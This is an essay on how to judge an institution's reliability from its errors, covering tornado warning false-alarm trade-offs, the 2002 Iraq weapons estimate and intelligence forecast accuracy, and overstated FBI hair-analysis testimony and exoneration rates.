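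An invented season has 1,160 storms: 1,000 with a 1% chance of producing a tornado, 100 with a 10% chance, 50 with a 30% chance and 10 with an 80% chance. On average, these storms produce 43 tornadoes. The forecaster knows these probabilities and only has to choose a threshold for issuing warnings. The total penalty below is 1 for each warning plus 20 for each tornado that arrives without one.

| Warn when the chance is at least | Warnings | False-alarm ratio | Tornadoes detected | Total cost |
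|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,160 | 96% | 100% | 1,160 |
| 5% | 160 | 79% | 77% | 360 |
| 20% | 60 | 62% | 53% | 460 |
| 50% | 10 | 20% | 19% | 710 |

Under the tornado warning policy that costs the public least, 79% of warnings are false alarms. A forecaster who warned only when the chance of a tornado reached 50% would look far more reliable, because four in five warnings would come true, but the public's costs would nearly double.

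C and L are hard to estimate. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, and values that time at $2.7 billion. If a life is worth $10 million, warnings would have had to prevent 270 deaths a year to cover that cost, or fewer if they also prevented injuries. That is a high standard, although many people under a warning carry on as usual and lose little time. Warnings in those years covered whole counties. Since October 2007, forecasters have drawn the warning area around the storm's likely path, so each false alarm takes up less of people's time, without making a miss more likely.

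A 30% chance of a tornado somewhere in the warned area means a much smaller chance of one at any particular house. Warnings can still be worth following, because sheltering may only take half an hour in a basement, and death is far more than 20 times as bad as that. People in mobile homes are officially advised to find shelter elsewhere, so sheltering is harder for them, but a tornado is also more dangerous. One warning has to serve both households. If forecasters published a probability, each household could decide how high it must be before they take shelter, provided people can use probabilities sensibly. NOAA is working on probabilities for its warning software, as a recommendation to the forecaster.

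### What the Service gave up after 2011

In fiscal years 2003 to 2005, 74% to 77% of tornado warnings were false alarms, the detection rate was 75% to 79%, and the lead time was 13 minutes, according to the National Weather Service's *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President's Budget* (2006). When the National Weather Service missed its false-alarm target in 2005, it explained that with the technology of the day, a higher detection rate brought a higher false-alarm ratio. It added that emergency managers and the media had said in surveys that more false alarms were "tolerable" if they meant earlier and more accurate warnings.

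Forecasters seem to have begun requiring stronger evidence before issuing warnings after the tornadoes of spring 2011, one of which struck Joplin, Missouri. After that year, they warned of a smaller share of tornadoes and gave less notice, while the false-alarm ratio fell slightly. Bewley and colleagues could not establish the cause, but they cite Brooks and Correia's *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (2018) for the suggestion that forecasters had raised their standard of evidence. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports the same explanation, that skill was unchanged but the Service had "a higher threshold for warning".

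Such a change can lose more than it saves. The example here uses round numbers, since the Service changed its way of counting in 2007 and its figures from before and after are not strictly comparable. Suppose there are 1,000 tornadoes. An older policy detects 75% of them and 75% of its warnings are false, so it issues 3,000 warnings. A newer policy detects 60% and 70% of its warnings are false, so it issues 2,000. Of the 1,000 warnings dropped, 150 would have been right, so the storms that no longer get a warning had a 15% chance of a tornado, three times the threshold in the example above. Dropping those warnings saves 1,000 in sheltering and loses 3,000 in damage.

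That calculation assumes that people obey every warning. If false alarms make people less likely to obey, the newer policy could still be better. At full obedience, the older policy is worth 12,000 in the same units (750 × 20, minus 3,000) and the newer one 10,000. So the newer one is better only if its lower false-alarm ratio raises the share of people who respond by more than a fifth.

### Whether people stop listening

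Weather forecasters use the term "cry wolf" effect for the danger that false alarms will lead people to ignore later warnings. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reviews the older research on hurricanes and floods, most of which found no sign of this effect.

The strongest evidence for the effect in tornadoes comes from the economists Simmons and Sutter. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), they ran a regression on US tornado casualties from 1986 onwards and found that tornadoes caused more casualties where a larger share of recent local warnings had been false. Trainor and colleagues, summarising this work, report that casualties were 29% to 40% more likely in regions with a high false-alarm ratio. If that is right, each false alarm does harm beyond the time people spend sheltering, and the threshold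 for warning should be higher than C/L.

A major strength of this design is that it counts deaths and injuries instead of asking people what they would do, but nobody observed whether the casualties had ignored a warning. Places with many false alarms may also have other features that make tornadoes deadlier, and a regression can adjust only for measured ones.

Simmons and Sutter had earlier found a hint of the same behaviour within a single warning. Longer notice reduced casualties up to about 15 minutes, but still longer notice was associated with more deaths than no warning at all (reported in Black and Ashley, 2011). One possible reason is that people decide the warning was false when no tornado appears soon.

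Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned households in 17 counties, each within about a month of a tornado or tornado warning there, and completed 804 interviews. They compared what people said they had done with the county's average false-alarm ratio over three years. People in counties with a higher ratio were less likely to have taken any protective action. Each additional percentage point lowered the odds by about 2%, so ten points would reduce the share who act from 50% to about 45%. The odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing fell by nearly 5% per point.

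Yet these people had little idea how many false alarms there were. On a scale from 1 ("never") to 10, 65% rated their frequency 1 or 2, although more than half of all warnings were false in most of the counties. Once other characteristics were taken into account, the actual share of false alarms did not predict how common people thought they were, and that perception did not predict whether people acted. This makes the main result hard to explain, because false alarms would have to change people's behaviour without changing how common they think false alarms are.

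There are reasons to doubt the result. Only 11% of the sampled households took part, and 31% of those interviewed were over 65, compared with 13% of the counties' residents. A more serious problem is that each county has only one false-alarm ratio, so the 804 interviews provide only 17 data points for this question. The three-year average also included the year of the event itself. If the event was a false alarm, it raised the county's ratio, and people there also had less reason to shelter because there was no tornado to see or hear. Trainor and colleagues themselves ask for "significant caution".

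Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such link in the southeastern United States, where neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether residents took protective action. Like Trainor and colleagues, they found that people overestimate the warnings' accuracy and that perceived false-alarm ratios are unrelated to actual ones. Oddly, people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to act. This may be because people who take shelter every time are more likely to notice when no tornado comes.

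The studies may disagree because they measure different things. Simmons and Sutter studied casualties, who are a small and unlucky group, and an effect on behavior too weak to show up in a survey might still matter among them. Lim and colleagues looked at one region, where false alarm ratios may vary too little to reveal an effect. If Trainor's 17 events produced the link in the way suggested above, the two surveys don't conflict.

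Even if correct, Trainor's estimates give limited support for raising the threshold. In the comparison of policies above, the false-alarm ratio fell by five points. At 2% per point, that drop would raise the share of people who respond by at most a tenth, but the newer policy needed an increase of a fifth. The larger estimate, for sheltering, would produce an increase of a fifth only where fewer than about one in four people already shelter. Simmons and Sutter's result is a better reason to worry about false alarms.

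### Losing trust and winning it back

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk, argued in 1993 that trust is easier to lose than to gain. If so, an institution that makes frequent errors should struggle to keep the public's trust, even if it has good reasons for making them.

An error can rationally change people's trust more than a correct statement does. In the Bayesian example at the start, the layperson learned much more from each error than from each correct statement, because errors were rarer. So a drop in trust after one mistake, whether a bad jobs figure or a study that failed to replicate, does not show that the public is unfair.

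A tornado warning that comes true should raise trust more than a false alarm lowers it. Suppose 70% of a good service's warnings are false alarms, compared with 90% of a poor one's. A false alarm then multiplies the odds that the service is poor by only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, while a correct warning divides them by 3, so one correct warning should more than make up for four false alarms. Even someone who thinks the service is poor could reasonably heed its warnings if they would take shelter at a 5% chance of a tornado, because one in ten of those warnings is right.

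Real listeners don't seem to track false alarms this way. If each false alarm did lasting damage, people who had lived for years with mostly false warnings should have thought false alarms common, but most of Trainor's respondents thought them rare. Trust in local weather providers was slightly lower in counties with higher false-alarm ratios, with a correlation of −0.12. People who trusted their providers more also thought false alarms rarer, but either could influence the other, since someone who likes a forecaster may forgive or forget false alarms. Trainor and colleagues also describe work by Ripberger and colleagues, who linked both false alarms and missed tornadoes to lower trust in the Service, and lower trust to a weaker response to hypothetical future warnings. A forecaster who raises the threshold for warnings to protect public trust therefore risks losing some of it through missed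 tornadoes.

Misses are also easier to notice than false alarms, because an unwarned tornado leaves wreckage and nobody announces that a warning was false. The Service's loudest current critics complain about misses. *Southwest severe weather outbreak raises concerns about NWS warnings* (Gerard, 2026), written after storms in the Southwest in October 2026, describes a tornado near San Mateo, New Mexico, that had no warning although its debris showed clearly on radar. Gerard, who spent a career in the agency, argues that warnings stopped being its top priority once managers considered the problem solved, and that specialists should issue them instead of the generalists in 122 local offices. Gerard's examples, some of which came from colleagues or social media, are selected bad cases, so they can't show how common such failures are. But the official figures show the same decline since 2011,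 which is why Gerard does not attribute it to the staff cuts of 2025.

The trade-off does not excuse every false alarm. Between 2017 and 2022, false-alarm ratios, detection rates and lead times differed considerably between forecast offices, even among those with similar numbers of tornadoes. Bewley and colleagues could not find out why, but suggest experience, training and staffing as possible reasons. A lower warning threshold would give an office more false alarms but fewer misses than its neighbour, so it cannot explain an office that has more of both. The Service also does not collect data on how the public responds to its warnings, so it has been choosing between false alarms and misses without measuring whether false alarms make people less likely to take shelter.

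## The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons and the record of intelligence forecasts

Anyone can check a tornado warning within the hour, and the Weather Service publishes its misses. Intelligence agencies, by contrast, keep most of their judgments secret, so outsiders usually learn of one only when a government has used it in public or when it has gone badly wrong. Both happened with the October 2002 American estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The United States invaded five months later, and its searchers found neither stockpiles of these weapons nor a revived nuclear program.

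### What the agencies claimed

The American intelligence agencies jointly produce National Intelligence Estimates, their most authoritative assessments. In *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), they rated their confidence in their main judgments as high, moderate or low, without giving percentages. They put the chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 metric tons, but admitted they had little specific information about it.

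After the invasion, an American-led team called the Iraq Survey Group looked for the weapons. President Bush also appointed a commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, to find out why the agencies had been wrong. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq compares the estimate with what the searchers found:

| Judgment in the estimate | Confidence | What the searchers found |
|---|---|---|
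| Iraq has chemical weapons | High | No substantial stockpiles, and no credible sign of production after 1991 |
| Iraq has biological weapons | High | No stockpiles and no mobile factories |
| Iraq has missiles that exceed the UN's range limit | High | Correct |
| Iraq could make a nuclear weapon within a year of getting the material | High | Never tested |
| Iraq has no nuclear weapon yet | Moderate | Correct |
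| Iraq is likely to have one by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | No attempt to restart the program after 1991 |

One could count three errors in five testable judgments, but the numbers depend on how one divides the judgments. The estimate's claims about biological weapons alone included separate statements about smallpox, genetically engineered agents and mobile factories, and a critic could count each one.

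Some officials disagreed with the estimate at the time. Most agencies believed that Iraq was buying high-strength aluminum tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought the tubes were far more likely to be for artillery rockets and considered the evidence for a revived nuclear program inadequate. The Energy Department's experts agreed with the bureau about the tubes but still believed that Iraq had revived the program.

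The public got a more confident version. The classified text begins its first judgment with "We judge that". *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), which the CIA released the same month, makes the same claim without those words.

### Why they were wrong

The WMD Commission concluded in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons. It blamed a lack of good information, serious errors in analysis, and a failure to tell policymakers how much of the case rested on assumptions.

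An earlier mistake in the opposite direction contributed heavily to the 2002 error. In 1990 the agencies thought Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they discovered it had been much closer to having one. Analysts resolved not to be fooled again, and assumed through the 1990s that Saddam Hussein was hiding weapons. The commission thought this a reasonable hypothesis, but analysts became so sure of it that they treated contrary evidence as proof of concealment. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story, although the tubes matched those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

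Nearly all the information about mobile biological factories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Some intelligence officials had serious doubts about Curveball before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the United Nations in February 2003, but nobody told Powell. He also used information from a second informant, whom officials had discredited almost a year earlier.

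British intelligence made similar mistakes. Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, recounts from Britain's official inquiry that an informant described glass spheres filled with poison gas to MI6. The agency found the description credible, while noting that the spheres closely resembled a weapon in the film *The Rock*.

Robert Jervis, a political scientist who also studied the failure for the US government, argues in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that better work would have made the agencies' judgments less certain without reversing them, because their reading of the evidence was in several places more plausible than the truth. The commissioners thought the agencies should have come much closer to the truth, but conceded that doubts would have remained even if a spy had reached one of Saddam's closest advisers. On either view, the agencies can be blamed for stating their judgments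 too confidently. If they had called the weapons probable and explained how little evidence they had, they would still have been wrong, but readers could have allowed for the possibility of error.

The commission found no evidence of the political pressure that many people blame for the error. It relied partly on the fact that every analyst it asked denied having changed a judgment, but analysts who had given way might well have denied it too. Jervis gave better reasons to doubt that pressure was the cause in a letter to The New York Review of Books. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war reached similar conclusions, and the American agencies most exposed to pressure were among the dissenters. Politics may still have mattered later. Jervis also concluded that by the end of 2002 intelligence officers knew war was coming whatever they wrote, and had essentially stopped doing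 serious and unbiased work. That could explain why they did not reconsider when Saddam finally cooperated with inspectors and the inspectors found nothing.

### Whether Iraq was typical

The commission concluded that the Iraq failure was neither typical of the agencies' work nor a "perfect storm". The agencies had correctly assessed Libya's nuclear and chemical programs and helped expose the network through which the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan sold nuclear technology. But the commission found the same flaws in other work, and thought the agencies knew disturbingly little about the nuclear programs of many dangerous countries. Its chapter on Iran and North Korea is secret, so outsiders cannot check that part. A handful of difficult targets is also not enough to estimate the agencies' overall error rate.

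Richard Betts, another political scientist, argued in 1978 that some intelligence failures are inevitable. Leaders often dismiss correct warnings, so better analysis cannot prevent every disaster. The usual reforms either require more time than leaders have or create new problems while solving old ones. Assuming the worst, for example, prevents some surprises but causes more false alarms. Iraq is an example of this tradeoff. After missing so much in 1991, analysts in effect lowered their threshold for believing that Saddam had weapons, as forecasters can when issuing tornado warnings.

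If even a good intelligence service will sometimes fail, its failures reveal little about its reliability unless they are compared with its successes. Jervis says his two case studies, Iraq and the Iranian revolution of 1979, cannot establish how typical such failures are. Studying only failures also can't show whether the habits behind them, such as relying on unexamined assumptions, are just as common in successes. Successes rarely lead to inquiries. Jervis writes that if Saddam had had the weapons, few people would have cared that the agencies were too certain. Before the war, the same agencies correctly judged that Saddam's ties to terrorists were minimal and that Iraq would be very hard to govern without him.

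Defenders of the agencies often reply that the successes are secret. Some surely are, but even a bad agency would have some secret successes, and secrecy hides failures too. If a government acts on a correct warning and prevents the attack, there may be no evidence that the warning was right. The best solution is for someone with access to the classified record to score all the judgments, but American agencies have traditionally resisted that. According to Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, they feared exposing analysts to excessive criticism.

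### Keeping score in Canada

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied reports by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which advises the Canadian government. From March 2005 to December 2011, the analysts rated the probability of their forecasts from 0 to 10 in the internal versions of their reports. Readers of the finished reports did not see these numbers.

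The reports contained 3,881 judgments. A quarter were explanations of past or current events, and 15% were conditional forecasts of the form "if X happens, Y is likely". That left 2,315 plain forecasts, of which 1,943 gave numerical probabilities. The others used words like "could" or "might", which were too vague to score. Two experts from outside the division determined what had happened. As a test, they coded the same 50 forecasts and agreed on 90% of them. About a fifth of the forecasts with numerical probabilities had no clear outcome, usually because the wording was imprecise. After a few smaller exclusions, 1,514 forecasts remained.

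Of these, 94% were on the right side of 50%. Mandel and Barnes also computed the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The Canadians scored 0.074. Treating the vaguely worded forecasts as 50% predictions would have raised their score only to 0.097. The forecasts accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Philip Tetlock's study of political experts.

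The analysts were good at telling what would happen from what would not, but they were underconfident. Their probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 13 percentage points, mostly because the probabilities were too close to 50 percent. The correction that best fitted the data changed a forecast of 7.5 out of 10 to 9, and a forecast of 9 to certainty. The analysts were more underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts are cautious because they must defend their work to skeptical managers and readers.

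In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) later examined 3,622 more forecasts, 2,013 of which they could score by converting words such as "likely" into numbers. The scored forecasts were again well calibrated and somewhat underconfident. The key judgments, the prominent claims that busy officials are most likely to read, were as accurate as the rest.

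### How far the Canadian result applies to Iraq

Mandel and Barnes scored predictions whose outcomes later became known, whereas whether a country has a secret arsenal is a question about the present, and the country's rulers may be working hard to mislead others about it. The analysts did almost as well on the harder half of the questions, so easy questions don't explain the whole result, although some of the forecasts sound fairly safe, such as one that two unnamed countries were very unlikely to start an offensive war within six months.

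The forecasts were also made after the Iraq failure, when analysts everywhere had reason to be careful, so they can't show how confident the same office would have been in 2002. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, worry that training analysts to avoid overconfidence will mainly make them underconfident, and so less useful.

There is less American evidence. The closest comparison is Miller's (2021) study of nearly 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions between 1957 and 1966. Close to 80% of the testable ones were correct. Accuracy was very low in the late 1950s and very high in the 1960s, which Miller credits to learning from early failures. If one in five such judgments is wrong, the mistake about Iraq's nuclear program was not very surprising, especially since the agencies had only moderate confidence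 about when Iraq would get a weapon. Their errors about chemical and biological weapons are harder to excuse because they made those judgments with high confidence.

Friedman also describes a study by Stastny and Lehner of 99 forecasts by American analysts. The forecasts were overconfident on some subjects, underconfident on others and poorly calibrated overall. However, the reports gave no numerical probabilities, so readers had to guess what the analysts meant. *Too soon to tell*, a commentary on the study, points out that these guesses closely tracked the readers' own opinions.

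### Overconfident officials

Friedman's own study covers 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 countries, who took surveys at four defense colleges between 2015 and 2023. Each official read 30 to 40 statements, for example that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined, and estimated the probability that each was true. Statements they rated 90% likely were true only 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score, on which lower is better, was 0.280. Most of them would have done better by answering 50% to everything, which scores 0.250.

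They were also too inclined to believe whatever the question suggested. Friedman asked half of one group how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half how likely the reverse was. The two averages should add up to about 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%. Friedman sees the same danger in how analysts approached Iraq's aluminum tubes. They asked how likely it was that the tubes were for centrifuges, when they should have compared all the possible uses.

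The officials' score of 0.280 and the Canadian analysts' 0.074 are not directly comparable, because the tasks were very different. Friedman's officials answered quickly, without looking anything up, while the Canadian analysts wrote about their own specialties and had managers and colleagues review the results. Friedman suggests that such review may hold back people's natural overconfidence, or even overcorrect it. If so, a reviewed written forecast deserves more trust than an official's remark in an interview. Two minutes of reading about earlier participants' overconfidence improved the average score from 0.291 to 0.274, which is still worse than always answering 50%.

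The Iraq estimate was wrong even though several agencies had checked it. Reviewers can catch a colleague's mistake if they don't share it, but most of these reviewers also believed that Saddam was hiding weapons.

### One terrible error and a good average

A low average error rate can hide failures on the most important questions. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 judgments, ten of which could lead to a war. If it is wrong on 6% of the ordinary ones and half of the ten, its overall error rate is 6.4%, barely higher than if it were wrong on 6% of both kinds. Mandel and Barnes found that the Canadian analysts were about as good at telling what would happen on important questions as on lesser ones. That is some reassurance, but few of those questions can have been as important as whether to invade a country.

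The harm an error does is a poor measure of how unreliable its author is. The estimate was so damaging because of the war that followed, but equally careless work on an obscure subject would have been just as good a reason to doubt the agencies. The stakes matter when someone decides whether to act. A household can reasonably shelter from a tornado when the chance of one is only 5%, because sheltering takes little effort. An invasion kills many people and cannot be undone, so a government needs to be far surer of a claim before invading on the strength of it.

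Errors that share a cause are also weaker evidence than independent ones. Suppose a good agency is wrong in 10% of its important judgments and a poor one in 40%, and a layperson thinks there is a 20% chance that the agency is poor. Each independent error multiplies the odds that it is poor by 4. Four such errors, on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and delivery drones, would raise the probability to 98%. If the belief that Saddam was hiding weapons caused all four, they count as roughly one error, and the probability rises only to 50%. The right figure is probably in between, since Curveball's inventions and the misreading of the tubes were partly separate mistakes.

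The shared cause also weakens the defense that everyone else believed it too. Foreign services had watched Saddam deceive the same inspectors, so their agreement was weaker confirmation than it appeared. The president's daily briefings had a similar problem, because several reports on one topic could seem to confirm one another even when they all came from the same source.

The agencies' use of an informant whom officials had already discredited is stronger evidence against them than their wrong conclusion, because a careful service would very rarely rely on such a source.

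### The warnings about Ukraine

American officials made their next famous public predictions before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They began warning of an attack in late 2021, and on 18 February 2022 President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade and would target Kyiv. Russia attacked on 24 February. Because officials gave the warning publicly before the invasion, nobody could have selected it afterwards for being right, which makes it much better evidence than a secret success.

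Officials were wrong about what would happen next. The press reported in early February that General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, had told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Russian troops never took the city and withdrew from around it about five weeks after the invasion began. In March, Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators that he had been wrong to doubt the Ukrainians' will to fight.

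People whose distrust after Iraq led them to ignore the American warning that Russia would attack Ukraine had to rely on other forecasts, and some of those were worse. France's military chief, General Thierry Burkhard, said afterwards that French intelligence had expected Russia to choose another option because conquering Ukraine would be so costly. French intelligence was right about the cost, which the Americans underestimated, but it failed to predict the attack.

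The 2002 Iraq estimate was a poor guide to whether the warning that Russia would invade Ukraine was reliable, because the evidence was so different. Russia had massed well over 100,000 troops on Ukraine's borders, and anyone could see many of them in commercial satellite images, whereas outsiders had no comparable way to check for hidden weapons in Iraq. The accuracy of the invasion warning was also a weak reason to believe the prediction that Kyiv would fall quickly, because that prediction depended on how hard people would fight, which satellites cannot show.

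## FBI hair analysis and wrongful convictions

The error in the Iraq weapons estimate became public because American searchers went there and looked for the weapons. When an expert at a criminal trial linked a hair to the wrong person, usually nobody re-examined the evidence after the conviction. For decades, hair examiners at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had very few known errors, mainly because there was hardly any way to discover one before DNA testing.

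### What a hair examiner could properly say

An examiner puts a hair from the crime scene beside hairs from a known person, usually about 50, under a pair of linked microscopes and compares more than 20 features, such as pigment and the central core. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Microscopic Hair Comparison*, examiners can typically reach one of two conclusions, that the hairs are "not consistent with" each other or that they are "microscopically indistinguishable".

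The value of the second conclusion depends on how many other people's hair would look the same. If one person in 10,000 would pass the comparison, the finding multiplies the odds that the hair is the defendant's by 10,000. If one in five would, it multiplies them by only 5. Nobody knows the real figure. *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* (Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues, 2023) also points out that, because hairs from one head vary, examiners sometimes compared the crime-scene hair with the range of features in the whole sample of 50, which makes a match easier to find.

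An examiner could therefore properly testify that the defendant was one of an unknown number of people who might be the source of the hair. A leading researcher in the field had said as much by 1976. Examiners go too far when they claim that the hair came from one particular person, put a probability on the match or call a chance match rare, or cite long experience as proof, for example by telling the jury that in thousands of comparisons they have almost never seen two people's hair look alike.

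### Three exonerations in Washington, DC

In 1982 the FBI examiner Michael Malone testified that Donald Gates's hairs were microscopically indistinguishable from hairs on a murder victim's body. DNA tests cleared Gates in 2009. In 2012 they cleared two more Washington men, Kirk Odom of a rape and Santae Tribble of a murder. A different FBI examiner testified in each of the three cases.

Errors by three examiners in the same unit suggested that the unit's methods were at fault, rather than one careless examiner. The Justice Department had previously treated the problem as one of individual examiners. The book chapter *Forensic Science Evidence* reports that an earlier task force looked at 13 examiners, only one of whom, Malone, worked on hair, and that scores of defendants never heard about its findings.

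In July 2012 the FBI and the Justice Department agreed to review old cases with the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). That November the four organisations wrote down what a hair examiner could properly say. Reviewers then read transcripts from pre-2000 FBI cases in which hair evidence had pointed to a defendant who was convicted.

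NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015) gives the first results. In 257 of 268 trials (96%), the examiner made at least one statement that went beyond the science. Of the 28 examiners, 26 made such statements in testimony or in written reports. (The Champion's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project*, by NACDL's director, puts the number of examiners at 27.) At least 35 defendants had been sentenced to death, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of those cases. Nine defendants had already been executed, and five had died of other causes on death row.

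Later counts, which Cole and colleagues collected, are more varied:

| Evidence examined | Number | Share with an overstated claim |
|---|---|---|
| FBI trial testimony, 2015 count | 268 | 96% |
| FBI trial testimony, 2018 count | 484 | 93% |
| FBI written reports, 2018 count | 1,729 | 50% |
| Texas examiners' trial testimony | 58 | 43% |
| State and local examiners, in cases that ended in exoneration | 99 | 39% |

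FBI examiners overstated their findings far more often in court than in written reports. In the case of Emerson Stevens, an examiner wrote that a hair could have come from the victim, then told the jury that it had "a unique pattern". Cole and colleagues think the most likely reason is that examiners wanted to win the trial. Testimony is also longer than a report, which gives examiners more chances to make mistakes, and many of the written reports probably come from cases that never went to trial.

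### What the 96% measured

Reviewers judged only whether examiners had claimed too much, so the 96% is the share of testimony that overstated the evidence, not the share of hair matches that were wrong. Cole and colleagues note that this figure is compatible with any rate of wrong matches, from none to all of them. An examiner who said that a hair was certainly the defendant's overstated the evidence even if the hair was the defendant's.

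The counting method also raised the 93% figure. A transcript counted as erroneous if it contained a single overstatement, even if the examiner had given a proper caveat elsewhere. By 2018 the reviewers had found more than 2,000 overstatements in 450 transcripts, an average of four or five each. So 93% is the share of testimonies with at least one overstatement, and the share of individual statements that were overstated must be much lower. The 93% figure matters more for a juror, because one claim of certainty can decide a case.

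A 2002 study by Houck and Budowle provides better evidence on wrong matches by checking microscopic hair comparisons against mitochondrial DNA. Of 80 hairs that FBI examiners had associated with a person, DNA testing showed that nine, or 11%, came from somebody else. The true share may be a little higher, since unrelated people sometimes have the same mitochondrial DNA. An 11% error rate is far below 96%, but still far higher than a jury would infer from an expert who called a chance match very unlikely.

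A wrong match also doesn't prove a wrongful conviction, because the jury may have had other good evidence. Most of the 257 defendants remain convicted. Overstated testimony can still be a reason for a new trial. *Hair Microscopy* (Committee for Public Counsel Services, 2018) describes the case of George Perrot, the first person in the country to win a new trial because of changes in hair science without DNA evidence of innocence. He was fully exonerated in 2017.

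Hair evidence can contribute to wrongful convictions even when examiners word their testimony properly. Cole and colleagues know of at least 129 people who were wrongly convicted at least partly on hair comparisons, and in most of the cases with state or local examiners, the testimony followed the FBI's rules. At Steven Avery's trial in Wisconsin, the expert called a hair "consistent" with the victim's and conceded that many people's hairs are consistent with one another. The jury convicted Avery, who was innocent of that crime.

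Cole and colleagues conclude that proper testimony did as much damage as improper testimony. Exonerations alone cannot establish this, because if most state examiners testified properly, most wrongful convictions would involve proper testimony anyway. The Texas figures cover convictions in general, and testimony was proper in 57% of those, compared with 61% of the state and local cases that ended in exoneration. If overstatement had misled juries much more often, proper testimony should be rarer among the exonerations than among convictions in general. But Cole and colleagues had complete transcripts for only about 30% of their cases, so they may have missed some overstatements.

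### Why the number of exonerations is not a rate

The National Registry of Exonerations, a project of three American universities, tries to list every US exoneration since 1989. It announced its 3,750th case in November 2025 (National Registry of Exonerations, 2025). By 6 April 2026 it had found 97 exonerations from 2025, the lowest yearly total in any of its annual reports since 2013, according to the extracts in The Charles Smith Blog's *National Registry of Exonerations* (2026). That total will rise, just as the 2024 total rose from 147 to 158 within a year of publication.

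These totals are a poor measure of how often courts convict innocent people, because they have no denominator and depend on how hard people search. The peak year, 2022, included 105 drug cases, of which 99 came from Cook County, Illinois, where police under one Chicago sergeant had planted drugs and weapons on people. The peak reflects reviews of old convictions rather than a surge in wrongful convictions that year. Criminal Legal News reports that exonerations won without a professional organisation have held steady since 1989, while those involving innocence organisations or prosecutors' own review units have surged. Exonerations can also take decades. A Pennsylvania jury first convicted Subramanyam Vedam of murder in 1983, and he was exonerated in 2025.

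In a 2006 opinion, the Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia calculated an error rate of 0.027% by dividing known exonerations, which were nearly all for murder or rape, by all felony convictions, including those for burglary and tax evasion. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) call this "silly" in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*. About 95% of felony convictions come from guilty pleas, and hardly anyone re-examines those cases.

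### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Gross and colleagues studied death sentences because people search hard for mistakes in those cases. Prisoners on death row nearly always have lawyers, and courts review their cases repeatedly. Death sentences make up less than 0.1% of American prison sentences but accounted for about 12% of known exonerations from 1989 to early 2012.

American courts sentenced 7,482 people to death between 1973 and 2004, and 117 of them, or 1.6%, were later exonerated in proceedings that began before the end of 2004. That share underestimates wrongful convictions for two reasons. Many of the prisoners had been sentenced recently, and exonerations took about ten years on average. Another 2,675 had left death row alive without being exonerated, usually to serve a life sentence, and few people kept investigating their cases. Gross and colleagues estimated that prisoners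 no longer under threat of execution were exonerated at about one eighth the rate of those still under threat.

To allow for both problems, Gross and colleagues used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a trial early or are still alive when it ends. Each of these patients counts among those at risk until the last date they were known to be alive, then drops out of the calculation. Statisticians call this censoring. Gross and colleagues counted exonerations instead of deaths, and censored prisoners who left death row in any other way.

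Suppose that courts sentence 1,000 people to death. Ten are exonerated in the first ten years, and 490 others then move to life sentences. Of the remaining 500, another ten are exonerated in the next ten years. The crude rate is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. But the chance of exoneration was 1% in the first decade and 2% in the second, so the chance of going through both without exoneration is 0.99 × 0.98, or about 97%. The estimated chance of exoneration over the 20 years is therefore about 3%. The Kaplan–Meier method, which Gross and colleagues used, repeats this multiplication at the date of each exoneration.

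"Rate of False Conviction of Criminal Defendants Who Are Sentenced to Death" (2014) estimated that 4.1% of people sentenced to death would be exonerated if all of them remained under threat of execution for 21.4 years. The 95% confidence interval, 2.8% to 5.2%, accounts for chance but not for errors in the study's assumptions.

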